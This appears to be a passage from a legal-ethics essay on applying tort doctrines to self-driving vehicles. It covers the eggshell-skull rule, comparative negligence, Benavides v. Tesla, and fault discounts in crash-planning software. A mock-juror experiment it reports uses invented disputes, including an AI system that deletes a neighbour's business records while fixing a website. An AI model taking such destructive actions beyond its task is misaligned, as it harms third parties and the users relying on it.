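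Their other objections concern fairness and the ability to pay. A New York driver owed $500,000 after a minor accident because the other driver's whiplash developed into a debilitating mental disorder. Contract law avoids such surprises by limiting damages to foreseeable losses. Fear of a ruinous award can make uninsured people too cautious, while someone who owns only $5,000 has no reason to care whether a victim's loss is $5,000 or $100,000. Victims who expect full compensation also have less reason to protect themselves.

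Calandrillo and Buehler would therefore make injurers pay only for the foreseeable extent of an injury. Frail people would insure themselves against the rest, under a legal mandate if necessary, or the state would compensate them from taxes. If neither was politically possible, courts would charge every injurer what a "normal" or "average" victim would have lost, even when the actual victim was unusually robust and lost less. The surplus from these "steel skull" cases would go into a fund for the frail.

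This proposal depends heavily on the difference between the normal loss and the average loss. In the dog example, the normal loss is 100 dollars and the average is 1,090. If courts charged 100 dollars, even a perfectly informed owner would choose moderate care under strict liability, so the reform would recreate the problem it was meant to solve. The fund would also stay empty, because nobody in the example loses less than 100 dollars. Charging 1,090 dollars for every bite would fix both problems, but courts would have to estimate the average loss for every kind of accident, which Posner thinks would be very difficult.

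Calandrillo and Buehler reply that frail victims are rare, and that it would cost too much for all 211 million American drivers to take extra precautions for them, such as fitting additional bumpers. But rare victims can still account for much of the harm. In the example with a mean of 14,900 dollars, 1 per cent of victims suffer a third of the total loss. Calandrillo and Buehler also concede that the eggshell rule does little damage to incentives under ordinary negligence law if courts set the standard of care correctly, because injurers can then avoid liability altogether by being careful. Most claims against drivers fall under negligence.

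The objections based on ignorance and surprise are weaker still for a company with a large fleet of self-driving vehicles. A driver who causes one collision of the kind described earlier has a 1 per cent chance of owing 500,000 dollars. A company whose vehicles cause a thousand such collisions can expect about ten claims of that size and a total bill of around 14.9 million dollars for all the collisions. It can estimate both figures from injury statistics, so it can budget for frail victims without knowing in advance who they will be.

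### Three possible translations

A designer could turn the eggshell rule into an instruction for a vehicle in three ways. The vehicle could give full weight to any frailty it detects, make a general allowance for frailty it can't detect, or ignore frailty altogether.

Suppose the person on the kerb in the running example is frail and has a 0.7 rather than a 0.4 chance of dying if the vehicle swerves. The two pedestrians in the lane still have a 0.3 chance each. For the general allowance, suppose also that one person in ten is frail and that frailty raises anyone's risk by the same proportion, three quarters.

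| Treatment of frailty | Estimated deaths if it stays | Estimated deaths if it swerves | Choice | True expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count known frailty fully | 0.6 | 0.7 | Stay in lane | 0.6 |
| Make a general allowance | 0.645 | 0.43 | Swerve | 0.7 |
| Ignore frailty | 0.6 | 0.4 | Swerve | 0.7 |

Counting known frailty is expected-harm minimisation with better information. It reverses the vehicle's original choice and would save about ten lives over a hundred such crashes. The eggshell rule gives this approach little support. The rule lets a frail claimant recover the full cost of her injuries, but it doesn't require anyone else to be injured in her place. *Paris* doesn't require that either, because the employer could have given the one-eyed man goggles without endangering his colleagues.

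Full counting would also lead to strange choices. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reports that women are 28 per cent more likely than men to die in a crash, and that drunk passengers are twice as likely to die as sober ones. If pedestrians differed in the same way, a vehicle that had to hit one of two people would hit the man rather than the woman, and the sober person rather than the drunk one. Given the threefold difference in risk between a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old, it would hit two 20-year-olds, each with a 0.2 chance of dying, to spare one 70-year-old with a 0.6 chance.

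The general allowance is closest to the eggshell rule's effect on an injurer, who can't identify frail victims in advance but will have to pay for their injuries. It doesn't change the choice in the running example, because it raises everybody's estimated risk by the same 7.5 per cent. It can change the choice when the vehicle weighs injuries against other losses. Suppose that the vehicle must hit either a pedestrian or a parked car. Hitting the pedestrian would cost a typical victim 10,000 dollars, but the average across all victims is 14,900. Hitting the car would do 12,000 dollars of damage. If its designers counted everything in money, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian if they used the typical victim's loss and the car if they used the average.

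A designer could also vary the allowance by place, such as by assuming that more people are frail outside a care home. In the running example, about 82 per cent of the people on that kerb would have to be frail for the vehicle to stay in its lane. An allowance based on location would therefore seldom change who gets hit unless the two options were already close.

When a vehicle can detect frailty, ignoring it leads to more deaths. The argument for ignoring it is equality, which is also one of the older arguments for the eggshell rule. Calandrillo and Buehler quote a 1958 article's claim that a physically weak person has "as much right to protection from bodily harm as a robust athlete". But equal protection can mean an equal chance of avoiding the collision, which supports ignoring frailty, or an equal chance of surviving, which supports steering away from frail people. Courts never had to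 choose between these meanings, because they could fully compensate each victim without taking anything from another.

The crumbling-skull rule makes a much worse instruction. Suppose the person on the kerb will die of an illness within a year, while each pedestrian in the lane can expect to live another 40 years. If a vehicle counted only the years of life lost, the expected loss would be 24 years for staying in lane (2 × 0.3 × 40) and at most 0.7 years for swerving. The vehicle would swerve into the dying person even though that person is the most likely to be killed. Discounting for the illness is fair when deciding what a defendant owes, because the accident did not cause the illness. Using the same discount to decide whom to hit would give people with a terminal illness almost no protection.

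### The helmet problem

A car that counted every difference in vulnerability would behave like the one in Goodall's example, which minimises injury by hitting the motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the same problem in a *Wired* article that Robohub (2014) summarised. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes Lin as saying that such a system "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm".

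An essay in Zócalo Public Square cites an estimate by the US road safety agency that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent. If a rider without a helmet has a 0.5 chance of dying, a helmet lowers that chance to between 0.29 and 0.39. An AI that minimises expected harm would therefore hit the helmeted rider if it had to hit one of them. The essay calls this unfair, particularly where the law requires helmets, and its author, a motorcyclist, might stop wearing one in response.

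The eggshell rule makes the injurer pay in full for the worse injuries of a rider without a helmet, but it adds no liability for hitting a rider with one. Hitting the helmeted rider therefore still leads to lower expected harm and lower expected damages. Capping liability at the typical loss would narrow the gap in damages but not close it, because the injurer would still pay less when the victim's injuries were milder than typical.

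The steel-skull proposal would do better. If an injurer had to pay the average loss for every victim, and courts treated a helmet like a thick skull, hitting either rider would cost a company the same, so it would have no financial reason to prefer one. But there would be some additional deaths. At the 42 per cent reduction, a vehicle that chose between the riders at random would cause about 0.4 deaths per crash on average, compared with 0.29 for one that always hit the helmeted rider.

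Goodall takes the example to suggest that either designers should withhold some information from the vehicle's decision or maximising safety is too simple an aim. Withholding information is more practical, since the vehicle can't penalise people for wearing helmets if the decision doesn't take helmets into account. But someone then has to decide which facts to exclude.

### Germany's rule on personal features

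In its 2017 guidelines, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport ministry, prohibited any distinction between people in unavoidable accidents based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.

This ban rules out fully counting known frailty. In the running example, the vehicle would have to treat the person on the kerb as having a 0.4 chance of dying, even if its sensors could somehow detect that the true figure was 0.7, so frailty could no longer be its reason for staying in lane. A uniform allowance for undetected frailty would comply with the ban because it treats everyone alike. An allowance for people outside a care home is harder to classify because location would be a proxy for age and health. Removing age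 and sex from the harm model, as one published planner does, would not remove proxies such as location.

Read literally, the Commission's list would also let a vehicle steer towards the rider wearing a helmet, because a helmet is equipment and not part of anyone's constitution. The reason for the ban still seems to apply. If it is wrong to select people because their bodies can withstand a collision, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable to select them because they bought protection.

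The Commission's ban does not conflict with the eggshell rule as courts use it. A vehicle could ignore frailty when choosing between people, and a court could still order its owner to pay for all of a frail victim's injuries. The ban also does not stop a vehicle from considering frailty earlier, as the employer in *Paris* should have done, because it concerns accidents that can no longer be avoided. A vehicle could slow down outside a care home or leave more room for a pedestrian with a walking frame.

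Leaving more room for one road user can move danger onto another. Goodall describes a patent for an automated car that, when travelling between a large truck and a small car, would move closer to the small car because a crash with it would probably be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone agreeing to this. Slowing down protects frail people better because it usually makes a collision less dangerous for everyone nearby.

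## Comparative negligence: how courts divide fault

A pedestrian with brittle bones may also have been careless, for example by crossing against the signal, and the eggshell-skull rule does not determine who bears the loss from that carelessness. Most courts now apply comparative rather than contributory negligence, so they reduce the award by the claimant's fault share, the percentage of responsibility for the accident that a judge or jury assigns to a party. Judges and juries have no exact method for choosing this percentage.

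### From Butterfield to Li

Lawyers usually trace contributory negligence to the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Forrester had put a pole across part of the road while repairing his house. Butterfield left a pub at dusk, rode hard into the pole and fell with his horse, although there was still enough light to see the pole from 100 yards away. Lord Ellenborough held that one person's fault did not excuse another from taking ordinary care of himself, so Butterfield recovered nothing.

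The contributory negligence rule rested on the principle that people should not make others pay for harm they brought on themselves. But under it, a slightly careless claimant recovered nothing, even from a very careless defendant. Judges softened the rule with the last clear chance doctrine, and juries often ignored the rule and awarded reduced damages.

California's Supreme Court dropped the rule that barred negligent plaintiffs from recovering any damages in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles an hour, went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found the taxi's speed unsafe, but Li recovered nothing because he found that she had turned when an oncoming vehicle was dangerously close.

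In *Li*, the California Supreme Court held that if liability depends on fault, the extent of the fault should determine the extent of the liability. It added that juries were already reducing awards haphazardly, which could only weaken public confidence in the law. By then 25 states had replaced contributory negligence by statute, and England had done so in 1945. Apart from Florida's highest court, judges had almost always refused to make the change without legislation, as the tort scholar Victor Schwartz noted in an article on *Li*. An 1872 California statute seemed to contain the old rule, but the court decided that the legislature had meant to leave judges free to develop the law.

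A few American jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply contributory negligence. The District of Columbia kept it for most claims but relaxed it in 2016 for pedestrians and cyclists hit by motor vehicles.

### Pure and modified forms

Pure comparative negligence, which California adopted, reduces claimants' awards by their share of the fault but lets them recover something however large that share is. Modified forms make the same reduction but award nothing once the claimant's share reaches a set threshold, called a bar. A claimant who is exactly half at fault gets nothing under a 50 per cent bar but recovers half the loss under a 51 per cent bar. The table shows what a claimant with a $100,000 loss would receive.

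| Claimant's fault share | Contributory negligence | 50% bar | 51% bar | Pure form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 51% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $49,000 |
| 70% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |

The main argument for a bar is that it is morally wrong for the person more to blame for an accident to collect money from the person less to blame. The California court thought a bar merely moved the "lottery" of the old rule to a different place, since one percentage point of fault could still decide whether a claimant recovered about half the damages or nothing. It pointed to Wisconsin, where courts had long applied a 50 per cent bar and had heard numerous appeals over whether the claimant's negligence equalled the defendant's.

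The supporters' argument is also weaker than it sounds, because pure comparative negligence does not reward the more careless party. If two drivers each lose $100,000 and one is 70 per cent at fault, that driver recovers $30,000 and owes $70,000 to the other driver.

### When several defendants share the fault

Courts also need a rule for when more than one party injured the claimant and one of them can't pay. Suppose the claimant is 10 per cent at fault, a company is 20 per cent at fault, and a driver with no money is 70 per cent at fault. Her loss is again $100,000, so comparative negligence entitles her to $90,000.

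| Rule between defendants | Company pays | Claimant bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability above a 51% threshold | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $66,667 | $33,333 |

Suppose a claimant who loses $100,000 is 10 per cent at fault, a company is 20 per cent at fault, and a driver with no money is 70 per cent at fault. Under several liability, also known as proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the claimant bears the driver's $70,000. Joint and several liability lets her collect the full $90,000 she is owed from either defendant. The company could then seek $70,000 from the driver, who can't pay. Some states apply the joint rule only to a defendant with a majority of the fault. The company would still owe the full $90,000 in those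 states if its share were 60 per cent and the driver's 30. Reallocation divides the driver's unpaid $70,000 between the claimant and the company in the ratio of their own shares, one to two.

When the law sets a threshold of fault, the result can depend on which people the court counts as one party. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case described by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. Pennsylvania's threshold for joint and several liability was 60 per cent. Because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, the court added the two figures, and at 64 per cent the employer became liable for the whole award.

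### How courts set the percentages

Section 8 of the Third Restatement's volume on apportionment (2000) lists two groups of factors for dividing fault. The first is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew about the danger, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the injury. A pedestrian who saw the car and stepped out anyway would therefore get a larger share than one who misread a faulty signal. The Restatement does not say how to weigh these factors or turn them into a number.

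Courts hearing cases about collisions at sea long avoided this difficulty by splitting losses equally. The equal thirds in *Carroll Towing* reflect that practice. The US Supreme Court replaced it with division in proportion to fault in *United States v. Reliable Transfer* (1975), seven weeks after *Li*. A tanker had run aground near New York, partly because a Coast Guard light was out. The trial court put 75 per cent of the fault on the ship and 25 per cent on the Coast Guard, but the old rule required it to split the damages equally. The Supreme Court kept equal shares only for parties who are equally at fault and for cases where courts cannot fairly measure relative fault.

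The California court had similar doubts about measurement in *Li*. It acknowledged that choosing a percentage could be perplexing on difficult facts, and that jurors might be tempted by a "quotient verdict", in which they average the figures each of them names. It thought guidelines and written questions for the jury would be enough to deal with these problems.

### An experiment with mock jurors

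In late 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when one of the apparent culprits is an AI system. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant judged two of four invented disputes, which produced 398 sets of answers. In every dispute, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued the person who had used a generative AI system and the company that had deployed it:

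- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings online, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI-generated warning to see a doctor. He followed a friend's AI diet plan, along with the friend's own advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
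- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from a server they shared.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on breach, causation and foreseeability. They then allocated fault three times. In the first phase, they divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Before the second phase, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, so they divided it all among the other three. In the third phase, they learned the rules for converting their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

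In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one dispute. They blamed it far more often when the company had contributed to the harm. About 40 per cent of answers blamed the AI for the leaked novel, compared with only 10 per cent for the diet.

When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI, they often gave its share to someone other than the company. Three participants had divided the fault for the leaked novel identically in the first phase. Their second answers appear below, with what the author would recover under comparative negligence based on each answer if both defendants could pay.

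| Allocation | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, although nobody's conduct had changed.

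How often blame shifted to the victim or the user depends on how much of the AI's share the company should have taken on. If the company should have taken all of it, as an employer does for an employee, blame shifted in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If the AI's share should have been spread in proportion among the remaining parties, the figure is 27 per cent. The lower figure is safer because American courts usually spread a missing party's share in proportion. Some of those shifts may still reflect participants changing their minds, since no comparison group answered again with the AI included, though participants did see their earlier answers.

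Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that a victim could still collect the user's share from the company. As they acknowledge, this would not help when blame shifts to the victim, because comparative negligence deducts the victim's share of fault from the damages before anyone pays.

### Jurors near a bar

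Bars also give jurors a reason to adjust their findings. A juror who thinks the victim was 50 per cent at fault may write 49 to save the claim. Nguyen and colleagues report that Best and Donohue (2012) found signs of this in real verdicts. Juries in states with a 51 per cent bar were less likely than juries in states with the pure form to put more than half the fault on the victim. But the states may differ in other ways, and the bar also affects which disputes reach a jury, because a claimant who expects to be found 60 per cent at fault has little reason to sue where that means recovering nothing.

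The experiment could separate these explanations because it assigned the rules at random. Participants learned either two rules without a cut-off or one rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or a 50 per cent bar. Only 3.9 per cent of answers given under a rule with a cut-off moved across it between the second and third phases, compared with 2.3 per cent in the comparison group, whose answers were checked against a cut-off they had not heard of. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. When the results for all four were combined, the chance of ending on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6.

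Under rules with a cut-off, slightly more than half of the answers had started near the cut-off, on the side that was worse for the victim. The proportion was lower under the 50 per cent bar, where 27 of 69 answers had initially put the victim's share between 50 and 70 per cent. Three of these then moved below 50. One participant went from 50 to 49 and repeated almost the same reasons. Another, who had learned that the company would owe everything if its share reached 51 per cent, raised that share from 10 to exactly 51, assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the dispute mentioned such a promise. None of the participants who crossed a cut-off mentioned the money when explaining their new figures.

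### Fault shares as measurements

Under comparative negligence, courts multiply a loss by a percentage of fault, which assumes that people can measure fault. The experiment suggests that people can rank fault more reliably than they can measure it. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Among pairs of parties who had both caused the harm by accident, participants gave the party with more duty or ability to prevent it at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. But when a participant answered the questions identically for two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other in 37 per cent of pairs, barely better than the 27 per cent from shuffling.

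People were therefore fairly good at ranking the parties by fault, but their rankings did not determine how far apart the parties' shares should be. The numbers were not necessarily arbitrary, because a few yes-or-no questions leave out a great deal. In the diet dispute, both the victim and his friend had caused the harm, and both should and could have prevented it, yet participants gave the victim 64 per cent of the fault on average. He knew about his kidney condition and his friend did not, and the Restatement tells courts to consider that kind of awareness. A court would also hear witnesses, and its jurors would discuss the evidence before agreeing on a figure.

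A fault share differs from an ordinary measurement, such as a person's height, in a more basic way because it always depends on the other parties. A pedestrian who crosses against the signal might get 20 per cent if the driver was drunk and speeding, and 70 per cent if the driver was slightly too fast. If the driver was not negligent at all, the pedestrian has no claim and bears the whole loss. Even participant B, who spread the AI's share in proportion, raised the victim's share from 10 to 12 per cent only because one party had left the list.

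Courts can tolerate this imprecision when they divide money. Under the pure form, overstating a claimant's fault by 10 points on a $100,000 loss costs the claimant $10,000, and smaller errors cost proportionally less. A bar on recovery requires far more precision, because a one-point error can cost the same claimant $50,000. Anyone who used fault shares as weights before a crash would need a similar justification for relying on them.

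### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

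In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported. The victims had no share. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the verdict as $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's 33 per cent share of the remaining $129 million, which was compensation, is $42.57 million. Adding the punitive damages gives $242.57 million, the total that CarComplaints.com reports in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

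So Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, as under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected all $129 million from Tesla. Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million, so if another jury had ranked the two parties the same way but assigned Tesla 23 per cent, Tesla would have owed $12.9 million less in compensation.

The jury also had to compare very different kinds of conduct. McGee's mistake lasted seconds, while Tesla's alleged failures were design decisions made long before the crash. The claimants argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that road, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and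 that no car then on the market would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. If this objection is right, it would eliminate Tesla's share of the fault rather than just lower it, because a maker whose product was not defective and carried adequate warnings has no fault to compare with the driver's.

Tesla (2025) made a similar argument after the verdict, asking the trial judge to find that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused and upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

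The fault share could also affect the punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that this limit should be based on the $42.57 million in compensation awarded against it, which would cap the punitive award at about $128 million and reduce it by $72 million. If the limit were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million, and the award could stand.

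## Using fault to decide who is put at risk

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* judged fault six years after the crash, and its percentages only determined who paid. A self-driving vehicle could judge fault before a crash and apply a fault discount, giving less weight to harm to someone who caused the danger. In the running example, the discount would apply to the two pedestrians who stepped into the lane against the signal. If it were large enough, the vehicle would hit them instead of the person on the kerb, causing about 20 more deaths in every hundred such crashes.

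Comparative negligence only divides losses, so the discount needs a justification from elsewhere. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (Kauppinen, 2020) offers one that draws on the ethics of self-defence.

### Responsibility for creating the danger

Kauppinen accepts that a driver should often minimise expected harm, provided that many small losses can't outweigh one serious injury. On this view, a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that crushes a thousand parked cars should set off the slide. But the driver should not simply minimise harm when some of the people in danger have lost their right not to be harmed. Kauppinen calls such people "liable", in a sense unrelated to paying damages. A person is liable to a harm if it would not wrong her because of something she did. She can be liable without deserving the harm or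 even being to blame.

In a case Kauppinen calls Reckless, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at the man, even though that would endanger one person instead of three.

Lost Runners has the same layout. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed route, jump over a barrier and land in front of Billy's car. Billy can spare them only by steering at a pedestrian named Ned. The runners had every reason to think the road was closed to traffic. They are no more responsible for the danger than Ned is, so Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer towards Ned and endanger one person instead of three.

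Because the two cases match physically, a general ban on steering at bystanders can't explain why Kauppinen's verdicts differ. But a reader who thinks that Billy must not steer at Ned either will see no contrast, and may take Reckless to show only that drivers should not turn a danger onto people who were safe. Another of Kauppinen's cases, Pushers, avoids this problem. Two people push a third into the path of a car because of a perceived insult, and the driver can either hit the person on the road or steer into the pushers. Kauppinen's account requires the driver to steer into the pushers. That is much harder to accept than the verdict in Reckless, because the driver has to save one person by endangering two who were out of the car's path.

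Kauppinen sets three conditions for being at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation:

- The person was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation.
- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

The marathon runners could not have known about the risk. If Tom, Dick and Harry had been running from a terrorist attack, they would have had no reasonable alternative. The victim in Pushers did not act voluntarily.

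Anyone who meets all three conditions is liable to harm in an unavoidable accident if the risk can be shifted to them. A driver who can choose must presumptively direct the risk at liable people and away from everyone else, ideally in a way that reflects each liable person's responsibility. Other duties can override this presumption. For example, a parent might not have to steer towards her own child, even if the child were liable.

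The argument for these principles appeals to fairness. Tom, Dick and Harry took a gamble and lost, and it seems unfair to make Sven, who merely had bad luck, bear the consequences. Kauppinen takes this idea from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence, where responsibility for a threat determines whom a victim may harm to save herself. The analogy is imperfect because the students are not attacking anyone, and the threat to Sven comes from the truck. Kauppinen replies that the unfairness lies in making an outsider bear the consequences of someone else's choice, and that this reasoning fits the sharing of an unavoidable harm at least as well as it fits self-defence.

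Kauppinen also suggests a defence based on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory that tests moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Everyone has an objection to a rule that exposes them to serious danger, but the objection is weaker if they could easily have avoided the danger. Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time instead of adding them up. Together, these points would explain why three reckless students do not outweigh one pedestrian. They don't show that the students' objections are weak enough to ignore, since each student still stands to lose as much as the pedestrian does.

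### Vehicle users and the lottery

The same reasoning applies to people inside the vehicle. In Conscientious User, Jerry maintains his self-driving car well, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either carries a high risk of death. Kauppinen argues that Jerry is liable to a low degree because he chose to use a machine that he knew, or should have known, could endanger others. Janey is not liable, so Kauppinen concludes that programmers should by default direct the larger share of the risk at Jerry.

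Kauppinen leaves open whether a human driver in Jerry's position has a right to put her own survival first, but a programmer has no life at stake and can't claim such a right. Kauppinen would not let users choose a setting that guarantees their own survival either. A user only has to accept a tiny chance that such an accident will ever happen, whereas a driver at the edge of a ravine would have to accept almost certain death for a stranger.

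Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that all users of self-driving vehicles share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all of them take part in a practice that endangers others. They reject holding the individual user responsible for a particular crash, because that user did only what the others did and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame, but it does not change who chose to create the risk.

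The two positions are closer than they look. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are concerned with financial responsibility, which an insurer can spread over millions of people. Nobody can spread a physical injury that way once a car is heading for a ravine, but a rule that applies to every vehicle spreads the risk of injury in advance, because each user accepts the same small chance of being hurt. When Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss whether to allow self-driving cars at all, they judge the decision by the risk each person faces when it is made, not by who is eventually hurt. By that standard, a uniform rule that favours outsiders is more like their tax than like singling out Jerry.

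The choice between Jerry and Janey is still all or nothing, although Jerry is only slightly liable. Kauppinen's solution is a lottery in which the car could be programmed to put Jerry's life at risk with a probability of 4/5 and Janey's with a probability of 1/5. Software could easily randomise like this in an emergency, though a human driver could not. Kauppinen offers these odds only as an illustration. If the difference in liability is as small as he believes, odds closer to even seem to fit it better.

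The rule for users also has exceptions. Kauppinen would fully excuse a driver who is the only means of getting a heart attack victim to hospital in time, because staying at home would place an unreasonable burden on the patient. The same should hold for the user of a self-driving car making that trip. A small child in the back seat did not choose the journey, so a car carrying a family might contain both liable and non-liable people. No manoeuvre would then put only the liable ones at risk.

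### A planner with a responsibility term

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have built a form of fault discount into driving software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths ten times a second, estimates the risk each path creates for every road user, and follows the path with the best score. The score normally reflects comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk. The planner considers only risk if every path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk or none avoids a collision, as would happen in an unavoidable-harm case.

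The planner first estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person. This depends mainly on how much the collision changes that road user's velocity. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner then converts this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

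H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash data, and c_area depends on the area of impact. The result approximates the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate models for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and sex.

A person's risk R at any moment is the probability of a collision multiplied by H, and the planner uses the highest value along the path. A 10 per cent chance of a collision with a harm value of 0.5 therefore gives a risk of 0.05. The planner combines the risks to *n* road users by means of three principles:

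- The Bayes term is the average risk, (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. Minimising it alone would amount to minimising expected harm.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users. It penalises paths that concentrate the risk on a few people.
- The maximin term is the largest harm value that anyone faces, however unlikely the collision, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It penalises paths on which somebody could suffer a very severe injury.

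A fourth term subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user receives a responsibility value r, from 0 for no responsibility up to but not including 1. The full cost is

J = w_B × Bayes + w_E × equality + w_M × maximin − (w_B / n) × (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)

where the w's are the weights of the principles. Combining the first and last terms shows what the subtraction does. In the Bayes term, each person's risk now counts as (1 − r) × R. A pedestrian with an r of 0.4 therefore has 60 per cent of the usual weight. The equality and maximin terms still count her in full.

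The 2022 text misprints this formula. Its last term should subtract the responsibility cost but subtracts the Bayes cost instead, which would cancel the Bayes principle entirely. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), prints the correct term and also divides it by n. Without that division, in a case with ten road users, any r above 0.1 would give a person negative weight in the Bayes term, and the planner could lower its cost by endangering that person. Geisslinger calls this punishment and wants to avoid it. The discount should affect a choice between people but never make hitting someone attractive in itself. An r of 1 is ruled out because the Bayes term would then ignore that person completely.

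The planner assigns responsibility for three reasons, the most important of which is breaking traffic rules. For each road user, the planner calculates the area she could reach at each moment within the limits of physics and traffic law. If a predicted collision lies outside that area because she could only get there by breaking a rule, she is responsible for it. Cars and trucks also receive a small r, however they behave, because their mass brings more danger into traffic, much as Kauppinen's account assigns some liability to Jerry. Finally, responsibility depends on who has room to avoid the collision, so a vehicle that runs into another from behind is responsible for the crash.

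Breaking a rule is only a rough substitute for Kauppinen's three conditions. The planner would treat the reckless students and the lost marathon runners alike if both groups ended up in the road illegally. Geisslinger and colleagues say that r should depend on the kind and severity of the violation, but they leave its size to future research.

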